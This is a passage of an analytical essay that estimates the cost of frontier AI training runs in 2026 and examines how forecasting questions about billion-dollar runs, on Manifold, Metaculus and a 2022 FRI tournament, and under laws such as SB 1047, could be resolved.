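On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks to work on alignment research and on protecting its models' parameters from theft, 机器之心 reported. A six-week delay from that date would end on 11 January 2027, and Nesov also puts the start of the run in January. The run had therefore not begun by early December and, whatever it costs, cannot be the first billion-dollar run of 2026.

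Nesov guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, five times his guess for Fable 5. The table shows the estimated cost of runs of both sizes, and of a run at the 10^26 line, assuming 40% utilisation. The GB300 prices come from the contracts described earlier.

| Chip, 16-bit arithmetic | Price per chip-hour | 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
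| H100 | $2.00 | $140 million | $420 million | $2.1 billion |
| GB300, cheapest five-year contract | $2.30 | $64 million | $190 million | $960 million |
| GB300, average long contract | $3.20 | $89 million | $270 million | $1.3 billion |
| GB300, dearest five-year contract | $4.45 | $120 million | $370 million | $1.9 billion |
| GB300, short contract | $9.50 | $260 million | $790 million | $4.0 billion |

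At every price in the table, the postponed run would cost close to a billion dollars or more. Using 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed would cut the cost on an average GB300 contract to about $670 million. Anthropic may also use Google's or Amazon's chips, and the price it pays for them could raise or lower the figure.

Nesov's guess is unstable, since a single statement from Anthropic changed it substantially. Before that statement, he expected training a leading model of 2027 to take about 6 × 10^27 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, which would have cost about $2.7 billion on GB300s at $3.20 an hour. Afterward, he cut the number of operations by three-quarters. The implied cost fell by only half because the new estimate assumes 16-bit operations, which take longer.

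Kaplan gave a reason to think even the lower number may be too high. He argued that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run. Computing would still be perhaps the most important resource, but companies would use it for experiments and artificial data as well as final runs. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this, since a $140 million run is a little over 1% of what the company probably spent on research computing in the first nine months of 2026.

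### OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6

Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so it probably cost less than $400 million at similar prices. The main uncertainty is reinforcement learning. A LessWrong comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that it had nearly reached the scale of pretraining for Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5. If this is true of GPT-5, much of its cost came from reinforcement learning, where each operation is most expensive, and the difference in cost from GPT-4.5 was smaller than the difference in compute.

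OpenAI has published loss figures for the GPT-6 models without the number of chips, hours or operations. Pachocki's data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

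A sudden jump in the size of OpenAI's training runs can't be the main reason for GPT-6.2 Astra's lower loss. GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.876, down from GPT-4o's 0.904. If every further tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by the same 0.028, OpenAI would have needed nearly 13,000 times GPT-4.5's compute to reach Astra's loss of 0.761. At GPT-4.5's cost per unit of compute, that run would have cost about $5 trillion.

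Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something else, such as better training methods or training data that more closely resembles OpenAI's code. Anthropic's figures lead to the same conclusion. Its loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.243 for Opus 5.5 in September 2026, while most of its new models stayed under 10^26 FLOP. The two companies measure loss on different data, as Radar Digital points out, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

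This doesn't show that GPT-6 was cheap, because OpenAI may have combined better methods with a much larger run, and the two effects can't be separated using the loss figures. The guess of 10^27 FLOP for Spud would put its cost at about $880 million on H100s, but it has the same weakness as the guess for Mythos. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. If Anthropic is right, OpenAI probably uses more computing for a model of the same ability, and the 10^26 line can't be used to estimate GPT-6's computing.

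A shortage of chips would not have stopped OpenAI from doing a billion-dollar run either. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened with 100,000 H100s. On that trend, the largest site would have the equivalent of about a million H100s by the summer of 2026. At $2 an hour for each, it would use a billion dollars of computing in three weeks. The size of known clusters is therefore hardly evidence against a billion-dollar run for GPT-6, though it was good evidence against one for GPT-4.5.

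### Google's and xAI's newer models

Google's runs are even harder to judge. When Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing its loss figures, some readers called on Google to do the same, according to 机器之心. Without the number of TPUs or the length of the run, a dollar figure for Gemini 3 or Gemini 4 would be even more speculative than the one for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

The supply of TPUs shows only that Google could do a billion-dollar training run. Epoch AI estimates that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. At $2 per H100-hour, using that much computing power would cost a billion dollars in less than eleven days. But many of those chips serve other developers or Google's own products.

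The main clue to the cost of xAI's next model is Musk's remark that Grok 5 would have twice as many parameters as Grok 3 or Grok 4. Suppose the number of active parameters also doubled, starting from a model that took 200 million H100-hours to pretrain. Pretraining Grok 5 on the same amount of text would then take 400 million H100-hours and cost $800 million at $2 an hour. With twice as much text, it would take 800 million H100-hours and cost $1.6 billion. On GB300s at $3.20 an hour, these two runs would cost about $510 million and $1.0 billion.

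Based on Musk's description, Grok 5 could plausibly cost a billion dollars to train, even before reinforcement learning. But he was describing a plan, and if xAI doubled the total parameters but not the active ones, pretraining on the same text would take no more operations than before.

None of the studies on Epoch AI's scaling list from April to November 2026 is about the cost of training a single model. They cover data centres, chip sales and company spending. In Poleg's chart, the record as of July 2026 is about $400 million in 2023 dollars, close enough to the $490 million for Grok 4 that a model from 2025 may still have held it. The chart includes only models whose cost Epoch AI has estimated, so a more expensive run could be missing from it.

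### Claims of multi-billion-dollar models

Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer, put the cost of training one frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion, according to *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, published by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. He estimated that a developer would need $20 billion to $30 billion in revenue to recoup that, and expected a newer model to replace the model within months.

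Cisco sells networking equipment for data centres and does not develop these models. Patel may have heard figures from customers who do, but the site's summary includes no source for the range and no description of what it covers.

A final run costing $3 billion to $5 billion would be extraordinary. At $2 an hour, that pays for 1.5 to 2.5 billion H100-hours, or 2 to 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is at least 20 times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. To spend the money on GB300s at $3.20 an hour within four months, a developer would need between 320,000 and 540,000 chips and roughly 0.7 to 1.1 gigawatts of power. The largest sites could perhaps supply that in 2026, but the developer would have to use almost all of a site for a single model.

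The range makes much more sense as a full development cost. Anthropic probably spent about $5.4 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026. A company that replaces its best model every few months could easily get a figure of $3 billion to $5 billion per model by dividing its research budget among its models. Patel's revenue figures also suggest a broad view of costs. If a developer needs $20 billion in revenue to recover $3 billion, only 15% of its revenue is left to pay for training after other costs.

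## Why is it hard to settle a forecast about a billion-dollar run?

People have been forecasting the cost of the largest training run since at least 2022, but these forecasts are hard to settle. The wording of the questions often leaves open which costs count or how to price a chip-hour, and developers seldom publish what a run cost.

### Three questions and their terms

A forecasting site resolves a question by declaring the outcome and then scoring or paying the people who made predictions. On one such site, Manifold, users bet play money on questions that other users write. In *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024*, bettors at one point put a 73% chance on developers completing none that year. Another question, *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute*, stays open until the end of 2026. It shows a 55% chance, but nobody has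 placed a bet, so the figure isn't really a forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests) and 89 experts. Question 46 was about how much would be spent on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the superforecasters' median for 2024 as $35 million, and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the experts' median as $60 million.

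| Term | Manifold, runs of 2024 | Manifold, to end of 2026 | Tournament, question 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | New spending on hardware, electricity, staff, data and training | Compute for one model, not a research programme | Compute in the largest experiment, including unreleased models |
| Price | None given | Market price per GPU-hour, if Epoch AI makes the calculation | None in the question itself |
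| Dollars | Nominal | US dollars, no year given | No year in the question itself |
| Who decides | No source named; by the site's custom, the question's author | Developers' statements, Epoch AI's data or academic papers | A panel of experts, if there is no authoritative source |
| If no figure appears | No rule | No, by default | The panel decides |

The 2024 question's author expected "many edge-cases", and commenters soon found some. One wasn't sure whether test runs counted. Another wondered whether it would be one run or two if OpenAI spent a billion dollars on a failed attempt at GPT-5, fixed the errors and started again.

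### Applying the terms to Grok 4

The gaps wouldn't change the answer for a run that cost $50 million or $5 billion, but they could for Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million but which may have cost a good deal more.

xAI finished Grok 4 in 2025, so suppose the first Manifold question had been about that year. Hardware counts if it is a new expense for training a new model. xAI had doubled its cluster to 200,000 chips, and at $40,000 each, with all related equipment, the second 100,000 cost about $4 billion. If the whole purchase counts, the answer is yes. If only the value that the run used up counts, the answer is no, because staff would probably add just $100 million to $250 million to Epoch AI's figure.

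On the 2026 question, Epoch AI's published estimate gives a no. But the terms describe a calculation from a FLOP count and market prices, which can come out differently. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cites an Epoch AI figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4. On H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, that costs $700 million. At 25% utilisation, which is realistic for a run with a lot of reinforcement learning, it costs $1.1 billion, and the answer becomes yes. (The $490 million is lower because it assumes 246 million GPU-hours. For 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that implies 57% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, which is unusually high.)

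The terms require a disclosed FLOP count, and xAI hasn't disclosed one, so a strict reader could reject both calculations. But the terms also accept published estimates at face value if the source is credible. Tom's Hardware once wrote that Grok 3 could have cost $1 billion or more, and someone reading the terms generously could argue that this is enough for a yes.

The answer to Question 46 is a dollar amount, so it can't resolve yes or no based on Grok 4. If the deadline had been the end of 2025, the panel could have chosen $490 million, or about $226 million if it depreciated the chips over six years.

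### Why developers keep the figure secret

A rival who knows how many GPU-hours went into a model learns how much computing its developer could set aside for one run. The rival can also compare that number with the model's test scores to see how efficient the developer's methods are. Suppose a company needs 300 million GPU-hours to reach a certain score and finds out that a competitor needed 150 million. It now knows that a method twice as efficient exists and is worth looking for. A cost in dollars would also reveal the price the developer pays for chips, which its cloud provider's other customers would like to know.

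OpenAI left the hardware and training compute out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Developers do publish figures that help them. DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.576 million made the company look efficient, and Anthropic's statement about 10^26 FLOP supported its position on regulation. The published figures are therefore not a random sample, and developers are probably least likely to publish one for an expensive model that disappointed them.

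### What a missing figure does to a question

If a prediction market question resolves to no unless someone reports a billion-dollar run, its price reflects the chance of a report as well as the chance of a run. Suppose there is a 40% chance that such a run has taken place and, if it has, a 25% chance that someone will report it in time. The fair price is then 10%, so anyone who read the price as the probability of a run would get a figure four times too low.

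Secrecy can also keep forecasters from knowing about a run that has already finished. The tournament's forecasters stopped updating their predictions on 31 October 2022. GPT-4 had finished training that August, but OpenAI didn't announce it until the following March. The run cost an estimated $40 million amortised or $78 million at rental prices, so the superforecasters' prediction of $35 million for the end of 2024 was already too low on either estimate. The experts' prediction of $60 million was too low only at rental prices.

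Unreleased models counted under question 46, but Hadshar couldn't tell whether the forecasters had considered them or had misunderstood the terms. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed in 2020 that the largest unreleased run was two to eight times the size of the largest published one. If an unreleased run exceeded Grok 4's by the same factor, it would cost between $1 billion and $4 billion. There is no good evidence that such a run exists, but a panel applying these terms would have to consider the possibility.

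The 2024 question on Manifold had a similar problem. It closed on 1 January 2025, when GPT-4.5, the most expensive known candidate, had probably finished training but had not been released. If OpenAI disclosed now that the run had cost $1.1 billion, the correct answer would change from none to at least one.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative has better rules for missing figures, though its question is about compute, not cost. The question resolves yes if a developer publishes a model trained with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. A developer's statement takes precedence, followed by Epoch AI's estimate. If a new model comes out with no figure, the administrators wait for Epoch AI, or consult other experts if Epoch AI has stopped making estimates.

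The question also becomes void if new information shows that a model from before it opened had already reached 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 came out two months before the question opened. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so doubling that estimate would void the question.

The question's administrators ignore Epoch AI's confidence labels, so an estimate marked "speculative" counts as much as one marked "confident". This makes the question easier to resolve, but a speculative estimate of 10^27 could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction.

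Waiting doesn't help if the source of the evidence disappears. In *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), a question on Metaculus, another forecasting site, forecasters gave a 90% chance that the government would recognise a model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP before 2026. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, very likely because President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI that day, which ended the requirement to report such runs. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI lists above that threshold, came out about four weeks later.

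Questions about public achievements are much easier to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025, and the organisers could score the forecast because the result was public.

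### Relying on one estimator

Most of these questions depend on Epoch AI in some way. Its data are part of the "source of truth" for Manifold's 2026 question and the second-choice source for RAND's. Hadshar used its estimates to judge the tournament forecasts. One item in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* is whether Epoch AI will estimate that a run used more than 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

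That last wording is easy to resolve, but it makes the outcome depend on what Epoch AI publishes. The group has not published a cost for any of the largest models of 2026. A bettor could be right about the run and still lose because Epoch AI had not estimated its cost.

The answer also depends on which systems the group's estimates cover and whether they are adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI warned in 2023 that its cost figures covered only publicly known systems, but question 46 included unreleased ones. Our World in Data publishes Epoch AI's estimates in 2023 dollars, adjusted for consumer prices. If prices have risen by 8% since then, a run that cost $1.05 billion in today's dollars appears there as $972 million.

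The choice between rental and amortised cost matters more. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) collected forecasts from 25 people about several different years. Metaculus has resolved one of those years at $178 million, which is close to the AI Index's rental figures for Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini Ultra and several times the amortised estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so it almost certainly came from something like a rental price. The median forecasts for two of the open years are $379 million and $873 million. If whoever resolves those years uses amortised cost instead, these forecasts could look about twice as high as they should be.

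A question about a data centre avoids some of this secrecy, because outsiders can see the building. Manifold's *$100B AI training cluster before 2029* counts the computers and buildings but not the power plant. It values them in nominal dollars after "reasonable depreciation", but people could disagree about what is reasonable. If a company buys $55 billion of equipment and another $55 billion a year later, the cluster is then worth about $101 billion when depreciated over six years, or $96 billion over four.

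### How a law can fix the convention

Legislators have written definitions that settle most of these questions. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The cost was to be calculated from average cloud prices at the start of training, and the dollar threshold adjusted for inflation every year. The bill would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

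New York's RAISE Act originally had nearly the same rule, though it set a lower compute-cost threshold of $5 million for models trained to imitate a covered one. The final version has no cost test and reserves the strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a figure their accountants already calculate.

Both cost definitions specify what counts, which price applies and on what date, and that the developer does the calculation. The developer can do it because it knows how many GPU-hours it used, but a forecaster usually doesn't have that number.

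The $100 million threshold made the definitions easier to apply. At 246 million H100-hours, Grok 4 passes it at any average price above 41 cents an hour, so the exact average wouldn't matter. To reach a billion dollars, the average price would have to be at least $4.07 an hour. The answer would depend on which cloud companies the developer included and whether it used hourly prices or long contracts, and neither text specified these choices.

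### What developers have to disclose

Current laws require developers to publish little of this information. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report with each new frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses and summarises the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, but it doesn't have to include the GPU-hours, operations or cost of training. The final text of New York's law doesn't require these figures either.

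The European Union collects more information. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing used in training, the training time and the energy consumed. Regulators can request this documentation but must protect any trade secrets in it. The public gets a summary of the training data and a list of the models that the European Commission considers a systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $14 million on H100s at $2 an hour.

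These documents may therefore show that a model is above a legal threshold, but not how far above. Even an exact FLOP count wouldn't establish the cost, and company accounts don't break down spending by training run. A court case could reveal more, as one did when Greg Brockman testified about OpenAI's computing budget, but people writing forecasting questions can't count on that happening.

### A question that could be resolved

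The following wording uses the default test and allows for the likely absence of an official figure.

Suppose forecasters are asked whether any developer will complete, before 1 January 2028, the final run of an AI model whose computing cost at least $1 billion in nominal US dollars, whether or not the model is released. The cost covers all chip-hours that directly set the model's parameters, including post-training, the pretraining of any base model and, in reinforcement learning, the hours spent generating attempts. It excludes experiments, abandoned training attempts, artificial training data and staff. The hours of each stage are multiplied by the average price of one-year rental contracts for that chip in the month the stage began, as reported by SemiAnalysis. If there is no such price, the H100 price is used, scaled by the chips' peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic. If the developer publishes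 the chip-hours, those figures are used. Otherwise, three estimators named in advance each give a probability that such a run took place. A median of 80% or more means yes, 20% or less means no, and anything in between annuls the question. The question is resolved on 30 June 2029, and later evidence doesn't reopen it.

The eighteen-month wait gives developers time to release their models and estimators time to study them. Under the third rule, a missing figure doesn't count as a no. If Grok 4 were the only candidate, its roughly 15% chance of having cost a billion dollars would be low enough to settle the forecast as a no.

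With many candidate runs, the question could easily be annulled. If ten runs each have an independent 10% chance of having cost a billion dollars, there is a 65% chance that at least one did, even though each would be a clear no by itself. The three estimators may also rely on the same leak, which could make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

The second rule gives doubtful results for chips that nobody rents on one-year contracts. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, scaling by speed would price a GB300 at $5, but long contracts for the GB300 average about $3.20. The rule could misprice Google's and Amazon's own chips in the same way.

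A model that its developer keeps updating is also hard to judge. Under the first rule, the hours from every update add up, so a model could pass a billion dollars after several years without any large run. Counting only training from the twelve months before completion would exclude an older base model, even if the developer had spent most of the money on it. The estimators also can't judge a run they don't know about, such as a secret government project, and could only guess at the chance that one exists.
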